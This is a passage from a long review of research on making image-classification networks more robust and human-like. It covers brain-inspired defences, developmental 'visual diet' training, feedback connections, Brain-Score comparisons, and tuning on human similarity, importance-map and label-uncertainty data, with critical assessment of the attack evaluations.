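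The researchers then trained networks to have these preferences without brain data, by filtering the training images or adding noise to selected frequencies. None of these networks became more robust to attack or organised images in a more human-like way. A preference for low frequencies therefore seems to accompany the robustness without being enough to produce it. This also limits what to expect from the blurring used by Wolff and colleagues, which made CLIP's mistakes more human-like on degraded images.

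### Sampling an image as the eye does

A designer can copy the way the eye collects information instead of copying the cortex. Peripheral vision provides something like a summary of texture, and discarding exact detail might also discard an attacker's changes. Anne Harrington and Arturo Deza examined this idea in 2022 by making metamers of photographs with an adversarially trained network, an ordinary network and a texture model of peripheral vision. They then asked people to tell the images apart at various distances from the centre of gaze.

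People found it harder to distinguish images from the adversarially trained network and the texture model as the images appeared further into their peripheral vision. Their performance on images from the ordinary network changed much less. Adversarial training and peripheral vision may therefore discard similar information. The experiment measured people's perception, so it does not show that building peripheral vision into a network would protect it.

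In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a defence against adversarial attacks, partly inspired by the eye's constant small movements. Their network receives several copies of an image at once, each at a different resolution. To make each copy, a program shrinks the image, adds noise, enlarges it to its original size and adds noise again. It also shifts the copies slightly and varies their contrast and colour.

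This might help, for example, against an attack that raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by the same amount in a fine chequered pattern. Shrinking a 32 by 32 image to 8 by 8 averages blocks of 16 pixels, so the changes cancel out. An attacker can avoid this by using a broader pattern, but the pattern has to work at every resolution, which makes it more likely to be visible to people.

The defence also takes predictions from several layers of the network, since an attack that fools the last layer may not fool the earlier ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes how the defence combines these predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. A simple average would be more vulnerable. If nine layers score "dog" 3 points above "cat" and an attacker makes the tenth score "cat" 50 points above "dog",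 the average puts "cat" ahead by (50 − 27) ÷ 10, or 2.3 points, whereas CrossMax still chooses "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training, close to that year's record for an adversarially trained network. Later attacks designed for this defence reduced its accuracy well below that figure, though researchers have disagreed about how far.

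### Adding feedback connections

Most of these networks still process an image in a single forward pass. Feedback in the brain seems to help people recognise objects that are partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, so recurrent networks, which have feedback, might also recognise them better. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino tested this with 16 image alterations that other research had linked to feedback. They put objects on cluttered backgrounds, covered or deleted 40% or 80% of each object, or scrambled part of the image's spatial structure.

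Maniquet and colleagues kept data from 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 ms and chose from eight categories, such as cat, bus and fire hydrant. The 15 networks came from three families, some with feedback (recurrent) and some without. A layer that processes its own output three times does much the same computation as three layers in a row with identical weights, so a recurrent network may do better just because it does more processing. They therefore built deeper forward-only networks with about as many weights as the recurrent ones.

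Feedback brought accuracy closer to human levels, but no more than extra layers did. Larger networks of any design were more accurate, and the alterations that were hard for them were more like those that were hard for people. As recurrent networks grew, their confusions between categories became less like people's, but this did not happen with forward-only networks.

This is evidence against adding simple feedback to improve robustness to clutter and occlusion, but it doesn't show that feedback is unimportant in the brain. Maniquet and colleagues limit their conclusion to recurrence as researchers currently implement it. The various kinds of feedback they tested mostly produced similar patterns of performance, whereas feedback in the brain serves many purposes.

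### Comparing 144 networks on Brain-Score

Each of these studies changed a few networks in a particular way. Brain-Score, a public library of tests, lets researchers examine whether brain-like networks in general are harder to attack. Its neural benchmarks compare a network's internal responses with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. Its behavioural benchmarks compare a network's answers with people's, and its engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on altered and unusual images.

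Hoak and colleagues began with the 240 networks they could download from Brain-Score. They removed the seven VOne models and 89 others that were incompatible with ImageNet or the attack tests. They scored the remaining 144 on 105 benchmarks and attacked them with AutoAttack. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each average score explained.

| Attack budget | Neural score | Behavioural score | Engineering score |
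|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1/255 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships was statistically significant at a budget of 1/255, which is still a weak attack. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets because larger ones would have brought many of the networks close to 0% accuracy and left no differences to explain.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better, with positive or negative correlations of up to roughly 0.4. The best neural benchmarks came from V4 and IT at the two smaller budgets, while the best one at the largest budget measured responses to natural textures in V2. This fits the results of Shao and colleagues, whose networks gained more from later regions than from V1, and suggests that VOneNet may have copied one of the less useful parts of the visual system.

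Benchmarks based on fMRI brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness, yet training on fMRI data made Shao's networks more robust. Both findings can be true because the correlations also reflect other differences between existing networks, such as size and training data. Shao and colleagues changed only the training signal, so their experiment is more informative about whether brain data can help.

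Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust networks' scores clustered tightly, while the weak networks' scores were scattered. They take this to mean that specific kinds of alignment go with robustness, and propose training networks to score better on those benchmarks. But some of the 144 networks had undergone adversarial training. If these make up most of the cluster, the scores may simply reflect a by-product of that training, and raising them by other means might not make networks more robust. In the monkey recordings that Qian and colleagues analysed, adversarial training did not make networks more brain-like overall.

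The relationship may be clearer for unusual images than for attacks. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* compared 70 networks trained on ImageNet with human fMRI recordings. It measured each network's effective robustness, which is how far its score on unusual images exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. For example, if networks that are 76% accurate on photographs usually score 40% on sketches, one that scores 46% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Networks with higher effective robustness better explained brain responses to out-of-distribution images. Because the measure accounts for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the result can't be due merely to some networks being more accurate overall.

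### Texture and the meaning of a brain score

The weak link between brain scores and robustness would make more sense if the scores mostly measured something other than robust object recognition. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes networks' success at predicting brain responses to texture-like features that they share with the visual system, rather than to a shared representation of overall shape. Researchers have often taken this success as evidence that a network recognises objects in the same way as the brain, but networks that recognise objects more accurately do not reliably predict brain responses better.

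An earlier experiment shows how to test this. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people looking at pictures. They gave a network either the same pictures or synthetic versions that kept the texture but scrambled the arrangement. The network's responses to the scrambled versions predicted people's brain activity just as well as its responses to the originals. Information about the arrangement, which people need to recognise many objects, added nothing to the prediction.

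In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner studied regions of the visual cortex that respond selectively to particular categories. People easily notice when an object's parts are in the wrong places, but these regions did not distinguish natural images from scrambled ones with the same features. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive. A network could therefore match these regions well and still lack people's sensitivity to arrangement.

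Other recordings suggest that visual neurons respond to more than texture. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one that tended to make textures and one that tended to make objects. Neurons further along the ventral stream increasingly favoured the object-like images. The generators also differed in design and training, so the preference may not be for objects as such.

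In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) compared how 162 networks represent the similarity of objects and looked for properties that recur across them. The recurring properties were more closely related to an object's meaning than those found in only one network, and networks with more of them better predicted both monkey IT and human judgements of similarity. Texture alone does not easily explain this, although texture and meaning can overlap, since fur is a texture and also a good sign that something is an animal.

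Even if texture explains much of a network's brain score, a high score doesn't mean that the network perceives texture as people do. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) described textures by the correlations between a network's filters, which style transfer also uses. It found no connection between a network's Brain-Score and how well these correlations captured human perception of texture. This complicates the proposal to make networks more robust by improving their scores on texture benchmarks. The texture benchmark that did best at the largest attack budget tests how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in V2, and a network could improve at this without perceiving textures more like people do.

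## Training networks on images as a growing child would see them

A newborn's vision is blurred and faint, with little colour, and takes years to mature. Most networks train on sharp photographs throughout. If poor early vision helps people learn to recognise whole objects, engineers could imitate it by filtering the training images, without modelling any part of the brain in the network.

### Children who skip the blur

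Some babies are born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Surgery can give these children useful sight, but many later have difficulty with faces, especially judging how the features are arranged. The usual explanation is that the brain needs to see patterns during a critical period early in life, and these children missed it.

Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed a different cause. Much of the retina's development continues behind a cataract, so a child who gains sight late sees fairly sharply from the start. A normal newborn's vision is blurry. Any small area of the image contains little information, so the newborn has to combine information from large areas. A child who starts with sharper vision can rely on small details and may never learn to combine information this way. *Potential role of developmental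 experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* adds that these children's colour sensitivity reaches normal levels within days of surgery.

The clinical evidence does not clearly favour either explanation. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* reports that children treated after the age of five months do worse than those whose cataracts developed later in childhood. This could be because they missed the critical period, or because they missed the normal early period of blurry vision, which the children with later cataracts had. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports atypical face perception even in people whose cataracts were removed at two to six months. This is harder to explain with the blur hypothesis, because all babies still see poorly at that age.

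People whose cones have never worked provide another test, because their vision stays blurred for life. The participants in *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* had to be 6 metres away to see what people with normal sight see at 60 to 100 metres. Yet they did about as well on high-level visual tasks as people with normal sight did in very dim light. Blurred input is therefore enough for these abilities to develop, but the result doesn't show that blur is necessary.

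### Blur first, detail later

Researchers can control whether a network sees sharp or blurred images, which they cannot do with babies. Vogelsang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on faces in different orders. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), networks that saw blurred images first and sharp ones later did best. Networks trained on the same images in the reverse order did poorly, and those trained only on sharp images did even worse. Blurred images made the networks' filters cover larger areas of the picture, and the filters stayed large when sharp images followed.

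Katzhendler and Weinshall questioned the argument in their 2019 letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* In reply, Vogelsang's team suggested that going from blurred to sharp vision may be a compromise between the best performance and what is biologically feasible. Engineers don't face those limits, so the best order for a baby may not be the best for a network.

Faces may also be a special case. In 2021 Jang and Tong trained networks on a similar sequence of images, from blurry to clear, and reported core differences between face and object processing. Other researchers also trained networks on blurred images, usually in one or a few fixed stages. Their networks became more robust, but remained far from human levels of shape bias and robustness to degraded images.

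### Twenty-five years of vision as an image filter

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the development of human vision in much more detail. They collected published measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. During training, a program gives the network a simulated age, reads the three values for that age from the curves and filters the images to match. Tests use unfiltered images.

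Acuity determines the blur. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the width of the blur is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w ÷ (100 × x).

An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 600 feet. On an image 224 pixels wide, the program simulates this with a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 pixels for normal adult acuity of 20/20. To simulate colour vision, it mixes the photograph with a grey copy and increases the share of the colour original with the simulated child's age.

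The contrast filter works differently. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and angles, each with its own strength. The program deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold T and rebuilds the image from the rest:

T = P × β × (1 − C) ÷ max(t ÷ λ, 1).

P is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how much a newborn misses, and λ sets how quickly the threshold falls later in development.

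Suppose a photograph of a teapot with painted flowers has a P of 1,000,000, with β set to 0.0001 and λ to 150. Suppose also, for illustration, that contrast sensitivity is 0.1 at two months and 0.9 at ten years. At both ages t is below 150, so the division has no effect. The threshold is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 90 at two months and 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10 at ten years.

At two months, the filter keeps a broad pattern from the body of the teapot, with a strength of 5,000, but removes a pattern from the petals, with a strength of 40, and one from the grain of the glaze, with a strength of 6. At ten years, it also keeps the petal pattern but still removes the glaze pattern, which appears only later. At 25 years, C is 1, so the threshold is zero and the filter removes nothing. The two-month-old's teapot would also be very blurred and nearly grey.

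The human measurements determine how the filter changes with age, but not how strong it is. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of β, λ and the number of simulated months per epoch (one pass through the training images), then picked three versions of this "developmental visual diet" (DVD). All the networks trained for 300 epochs. The filter takes all 300 to reach its adult setting in DVD-S, the version chosen for shape bias, but only 75 in DVD-P, chosen for accuracy. DVD-B, which balances the two, takes 150.

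The filter also represents all of a child's visual limitations as changes to the image. The human measurements reflect immaturity in both the eye and the brain, and Lu and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, placed small learning networks behind similar filters. At the newborn stage, a toy's position could not be read out from the network, although a network trained directly on the same filtered images recovered some information about it. Immature learning can therefore lose information that the filter lets through.

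### Shape bias and hidden shapes

Lu and colleagues ran their main comparison with ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of clear images correctly. DVD-P raised these figures to 0.70 and 65.0%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S reached a shape bias of 0.90, the same as four-year-old children. Across the settings they tried, shape bias traded off against accuracy. The claim in Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026) that the method works without a loss of accuracy holds on ecoset for DVD-P but not for DVD-B.

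The diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs and in networks trained without labels. DVD-B classified more cue-conflict images by shape as training progressed, so its higher score does not come only from getting worse at texture. However, Lu and colleagues picked the three versions partly for their shape bias on this test. The settings worked on larger training sets without further tuning, but a test not used to choose them would provide better evidence.

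IllusionBench tests whether networks can identify shapes hidden in scenes. A version of DVD-S trained on ImageNet identified 36.21% of them, compared with 8.71% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.32% for one trained on stylised images. Training on stylised images is known to raise shape bias, so training on images as a growing child would see them seems to have taught the network something about whole shapes that the shape bias score does not measure.

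The comparison with vision-language models is less convincing. GPT-4o identified 15.17% of the shapes and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.24%. Lu and colleagues say they explicitly prompted these models to find the shape, but in the prompt they print, they only ask for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A model that named the scene would have been following that instruction. Both models are also old now.

### Contrast, blur and the order of training

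Lu and colleagues trained further networks with only some parts of the diet to find out which parts mattered.

| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

They conclude that contrast matters much more than blur, which earlier work had emphasised. They argue that strong patterns carry an object's overall structure while weak ones carry mostly texture, so deleting the weak patterns leaves the network with little except shape to learn from.

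The comparison is biased towards the contrast filter, however, because Lu and colleagues tuned its strength but took the strength of the blur from a fixed formula. A stronger blur might have done better. The contrast filter also removes much of the fine detail that blur removes, because it deletes weak patterns, and in most photographs fine detail is much weaker than broad patterns of light and dark. The table shows that this contrast filter works better than this amount of blur, but each result comes from a single trained network.

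To test whether the order matters, Lu and colleagues shuffled the filter settings, so that the network saw the same range of degraded images in a random order. After the first 20 simulated months, shape bias was consistently higher with the natural order. They averaged this comparison over three trained networks, which makes it more reliable than the table. But they measured only shape bias, so the comparison doesn't show whether the natural order also makes a network more robust.

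### How robust are the networks?

There is good evidence that this training helps with corrupted images. Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and compression. At the highest strengths, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on image-quality problems such as compression and missing pixels. As blur increased, its accuracy fell roughly in line with that of 20 people in an earlier experiment.

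The network's robustness to noise is more impressive than its robustness to blur, because it trained on blurred images but not on images with added noise. Networks trained with contrast development alone were also more robust to most corruptions, while acuity and colour development helped mainly with blur and compression. Contrast development may help with noise because noise mostly changes the weak patterns in an image, and networks trained with the contrast filter had learned not to rely on those patterns.

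The results for attacks are much less conclusive. At the largest budget tested, accuracy under PGD rose from 11% with ordinary training to 39% with the diet. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, it rose from 17% to 40%. But that budget was only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about 16 times as large. The diet makes the network harder to fool with very small changes, but these results don't show that it would resist an attack of the usual size.

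Lu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. Their figures need this check because, as Croce and Hein showed, PGD can fail even on a network with no special defence. Nothing obvious suggests gradient masking, though, since the filter is absent during testing and the network has no added randomness.

The study also reports better results under "black-box attacks". The term normally means attacks that use a model's outputs without using its gradient, but the study applied it to Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, which are corruptions. Under the strongest impulse noise, networks trained on the diet were about three times as accurate as those trained the ordinary way. This result is useful, but it doesn't measure robustness to an attacker.

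Lu and colleagues also trained control networks adversarially, using PGD with budgets of up to 4/255. These networks did well against related gradient attacks but worse than DVD-B on random noise and many other corruptions. They call the diet a competitive alternative to adversarial training that needs 4.62 times less computing time. That seems fair for corruptions, but adversarial training still has much stronger evidence of robustness to attacks.

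Robustness to corruptions and attacks generally increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, along with shape bias. But the three versions also differed in how long and how strongly they filtered the images, so the altered images could have increased robustness and shape bias independently, as with stylised training.

### A similar diet from another laboratory

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested a related idea in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained networks without labels on video that changed in five stages from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. They also trained the networks to respond similarly to neighbouring frames, because a baby sees objects change gradually. The study tests whether the order of training affects robustness, but it is not a replication of Lu and colleagues' work because its training had no contrast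 stage.

In one experiment, the networks spent the first 30% of training on about 35,000 frames recorded by a camera on a young child's head, followed by standard training. A simple readout then learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 15 classes. The table gives the normalised error on corrupted versions of such photographs, where lower is better. SimCLR and DINO are methods of learning without labels.

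| Network | Infant diet first | Shuffled diet first | Standard training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 71.5 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 70.3 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.7 | 89.6 | 77.4 |

The natural order beat the shuffled order in all four networks, and training with the shuffled diet gave worse results than training without the diet. This is better evidence that order affects robustness than Lu and colleagues' shape bias result. The natural order's advantage over standard training is less consistent, since it disappears for one of the four networks. Standard training also did not compare neighbouring frames, and that difference could account for some of the gain in the other three.

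Shape bias stayed low, between 19% and 45%, and for one network it was nearly the same as with standard training. The test used only three categories and a slightly different formula, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lu and colleagues. But the low scores fit their finding that blur and colour alone have little effect on shape bias.

Both diets are still small-scale. According to Infobae, Tim Kietzmann, the senior researcher on the study by Lu and colleagues, presents their diet as a small-scale alternative to making models bigger. Their largest training set had 1.5 million images, compared with 400 million for CLIP. The diet may add less to a network trained on web pictures, because many of those are already blurred or noisy, but it may still help the network recognize whole shapes.

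### Learning to see through noise as an adult

The diets degrade images early in training, but people keep improving with practice long after childhood. In Jang and Tong's 2025 experiments on noisy pictures, each practice trial began with pure noise, from which an object gradually emerged. Volunteers stopped the sequence as soon as they thought they could name the object, then painted over the parts of the picture that had helped them. Over four sessions, they stopped at higher and higher levels of noise, while their accuracy stayed at about 90%.

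People improved only on the kind of object they had practised on, though this pattern was clearer for animals. All 16 people who practised on animals got better at recognising new ones, compared with 13 of the 16 who practised on objects such as vehicles and lamps. In the second group, the difference between practised and unpractised kinds was not statistically significant.

Jang and Tong also examined where in a network the learning takes place. For each layer of VGG-19, they measured how much noise could be added to a picture before the layer's responses diverged from its responses to the clear version. In a network previously trained only on clear photographs, further training on noisy pictures of animals made the early and middle layers more tolerant of noise for every kind of object. From about the 13th layer onwards, tolerance kept improving for animals but declined for everything else.

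If everyday experience has already prepared people's early visual processing in this way, that would explain why adults improve only on the kind they practise. The results suggest that general exposure to noise can prepare a network's early layers, but that the later layers also need noisy examples of the objects the network must recognise.

Jang and Tong's networks became robust to noise even though they started with clear photographs, the reverse of a child's experience. A network therefore does not need to start with poor images to become robust to a particular corruption, provided it can train on that corruption later. The advantage of the developmental diet is that it improved robustness to noise the network had never been trained on.

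## Training networks on human judgements of similarity and importance

The developmental diet changes the training images but not their labels, and an ordinary label contains very little information. The label "cat" doesn't indicate whether a cat is more like a dog or a lorry, which part of the picture identifies the cat, or whether people would all agree that it is a cat. Psychologists can collect all of these judgements for use as extra training targets far more easily than neuroscientists can collect the brain recordings that Dapello and colleagues used.

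### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures, such as a lizard, a dog and a lettuce, and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the lettuce has judged the lizard and the dog to be the most similar pair. To get a network's answer, researchers take the list of numbers it produces for each picture. They compute a similarity S for each pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A formula then turns the three similarities into probabilities:

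probability that a and b are the closest pair = exp(S_ab) ÷ [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the pair the person chose. Suppose the person chose the lizard and the dog, but the network gives a similarity of 2 to the lizard and the lettuce, which are both green, 1 to the lizard and the dog, and 0 to the dog and the lettuce. The probability of the person's pair is 24% and the loss is 1.41. If training swaps the first two similarities, the probability rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

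*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) started from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, but covering only 1,854 pictures. A longer version of the work (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning networks directly on these choices nearly always made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example.

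They therefore used the human choices to build a teacher, a network that could predict what people would choose on new pictures. They took a large version of SigLIP, kept its weights fixed, and learned one linear transformation of its output. A penalty kept the transformation close to a plain rescaling, so pictures that had been near neighbours mostly remained near neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.24% to 61.70%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 66.67%.

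The teacher learned from probabilities rather than single choices. For each triplet, a separate statistical model estimated how people's choices would divide, for example 60/30/10, and the teacher learned to predict that split.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then ran the teacher on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and used its outputs to sort them into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. They then tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. A second penalty kept the students' weights close to their starting values, to preserve what they had already learned.

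### Agreement with people

To test the students, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: three unrelated things, three pictures from one category, and two pictures from one category with one from another. The table shows how often networks matched the majority choice on triplets of unrelated things, where tuning helped most. The middle column is a control in which the teacher had no human data.

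| Network | Before tuning | Tuned by teacher without human data | Tuned by teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 36.10% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 42.99% | 53.55% | 66.06% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.47% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.38% | 49.37% | 68.56% |

The control shows that the human choices mattered. Copying an ordinary teacher made three of the networks more human-like and DINOv2 less so, while copying the human-fitted teacher brought all four to about the same level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025, scored 61.3%.

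The figure for people is 61.92%, lower than for any of the tuned networks, but the human and network scores aren't directly comparable. Five people judged each triplet. If four of them agree, a network that gives the majority answer scores 100% on that triplet. The people score only 80%, because each person is compared with the other four and the dissenter counts as a miss.

After tuning, the networks also tended to be more uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. On triplets of unrelated things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. The gains were smaller on triplets from a single category, where ViT-B, for example, went from 46.04% to 60.02%, compared with a human figure of 65.92%.

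### One example per class, and new kinds of image

Muttenthaler and colleagues next tested whether the tuned networks were better at one-shot learning, in which a simple readout is given one labelled picture of each class and must then classify the rest. Tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image set, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

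One-shot accuracy rose nearly as much when Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned networks with the teacher that had no human data, so most of that gain did not come from human judgement. The human data added a small further gain in 80 of 110 combinations.

Accuracy under distribution shift was measured with BREEDS, a set of four tests in which the training and test pictures show different members of the same broad category. A readout might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every network improved on all four tests. ViT-B's accuracy more than doubled on some of the one-shot and distribution-shift tests, with a relative gain of up to 123%.

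BREEDS tests almost exactly what networks learn from the triplets, which is that a poodle belongs with other dogs. A network trained from random weights on the triplets alone did about as well as fully pretrained networks on two of the four tests, although its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP. BREEDS also draws its categories from ImageNet, so the tuning triplets probably included some of the categories it tests, such as poodles.

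Results on other altered or unusual images were mixed. Average accuracy rose most, by 5.6 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. It rose by 1.8 points on images corrupted by effects such as noise and blur, and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but the SigLIP networks got slightly worse at both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, changed little or got worse on out-of-distribution images.

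Tuning raised scores on corruptions by an average of 1.8 points when the same networks were tested before and after. The longer version also compares a tuned ViT-B, at 72.3%, with an ordinary one, at 34.3%, but the lower figure comes from another team's survey, so most of the 38-point difference is probably due to how the two teams ran the test.

None of these tests involves an attacker. A gain on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of robustness to attacks because nobody computed changes to its pictures to fool a network, even though the dataset is often called "adversarial".

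### Maps of what matters

A second kind of human data records which parts of a picture people consider most important for recognising the object in it. In the online game ClickMe, players mark these parts, and the game tests whether a network can name the object from them alone. On a picture of a monkey, players mark mainly the face. Averaging the marks across players gives an importance map, and ClickMe has produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

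Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared human importance maps with maps from 84 networks. A network's map is the gradient of its output with respect to the image, which shows where a small change would affect the output most. The best match between a network and people was 38% as good as the match between two groups of people. More accurate networks tended to match less well. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22% on the same measure. Only half of the networks beat a crude control, the average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

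Fel and colleagues then trained networks with a loss they call the neural harmoniser:

loss = label loss + λ₁ × (sum over several resolutions of the distance between the two maps) + λ₂ × (sum of the squared weights).

Before comparing the two maps, the program puts them on the same scale and keeps only the regions of above-average importance. The constant λ₁ sets how much this comparison counts, and the last term is ordinary weight decay. For a vision transformer, the match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%.

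The harmonised transformer also became more human-like in a way its training had not targeted. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with only some of the most important pixels visible, and gave them 550 ms to decide whether each picture contained an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary one needed more of the picture.

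### Where attacks on harmonised networks fall

Like attacks on adversarially trained networks, attacks on a harmonised network may have to alter features that people use, such as the monkey's face, and so may affect people too. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 283 networks. For each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then measured how well the perturbation's location matched the human importance map.

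Attacks on more accurate networks needed larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70), but those perturbations fell less on the features people use (−0.53). Harmonised networks did well on both measures. Attacks on them matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network, often distorting a monkey's face and leaving the background alone. A harmonised ResNet-50 tolerated smaller perturbations than an adversarially trained one (14.69 compared with 23.95 on the study's scale), but it was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

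The attack used only three steps of PGD, though, which is weak, and a longer attack might have found smaller perturbations. One result suggests this, because the most accurate ordinary network tolerated perturbations about as large as the adversarially trained networks did, even though ordinary networks score near zero under standard attacks. Linsley and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a much stronger attack, but only in a very small experiment.

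The result about location is also somewhat circular. The harmoniser trains the gradient that PGD follows to lie on the features people marked, so the attack will naturally land on the monkey's face. Harmonising might have removed the network's weaknesses elsewhere in the picture, or it might only have masked them. The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, could help show which. Showing the attacked pictures to people would also be useful, because the claim that such attacks would affect people too is based on the maps rather than on people's answers.

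### When people disagree about the label

The third kind of data is the spread of labels that people give to an ambiguous picture. Suppose 70% of people call a tiny, blurred photograph a cat and 30% call it a dog. An ordinary label keeps only "cat". A soft label keeps both shares, and the loss becomes

loss = −[0.7 × ln p(cat) + 0.3 × ln p(dog)].

Consider two networks that both give "cat" a probability of 70%. One puts the remaining 30% on "dog", and the other puts 29% on "lorry" and 1% on "dog". With the ordinary label, both have a loss of 0.36, because only the probability on "cat" counts. With the soft label, the first has a loss of 0.61 and the second 1.63, so training shifts the second network's probability away from "lorry".

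Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known dataset of this kind, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It gives the distribution of human labels for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. They reported that training on it improved accuracy on out-of-distribution images and robustness to attacks. The study appeared a year before AutoAttack, so its result for attacks needs the same caution as those for other early defences.

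Later work has used soft labels mainly to predict people's judgements. Wei and colleagues had about six people's answers for each of their 19,943 ambiguous digits. Tuning a VGG network on these answers raised the correlation between its uncertainty and people's from 0.08 to 0.74, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary digits. Tuning on one person's answers improved predictions of that person's choices by about another 5 points. These results show that a network can learn where people are unsure, but not that it will stay accurate on degraded or attacked images.

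### Would the mistakes be less absurd?

Training on human data might change which mistakes a network makes, even if it barely raised accuracy. Three vision researchers, Robbins, Daggett and Hout, made this case for a general audience in *AI doesn't 'see' the way that you do* (March 2026). Their example is a photograph of a hairless Sphynx cat, which many AI systems might take for an elephant because of its skin. In a shortened version, DT Next's *Vision gap*, they argue that a system closer to human perception might still confuse the cat with a tiger, but would be unlikely to answer "elephant". They recommend training on human similarity judgements, so that networks learn how objects relate as well as what they are called.

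The article is an argument rather than an experiment, and the best evidence for it comes from Muttenthaler and colleagues. Before tuning, ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Across ImageNet, pictures from the same broad category moved closer together and pictures from different categories moved apart. When a tuned network and a control network disagreed, every participant in that experiment sided more often with the tuned one.

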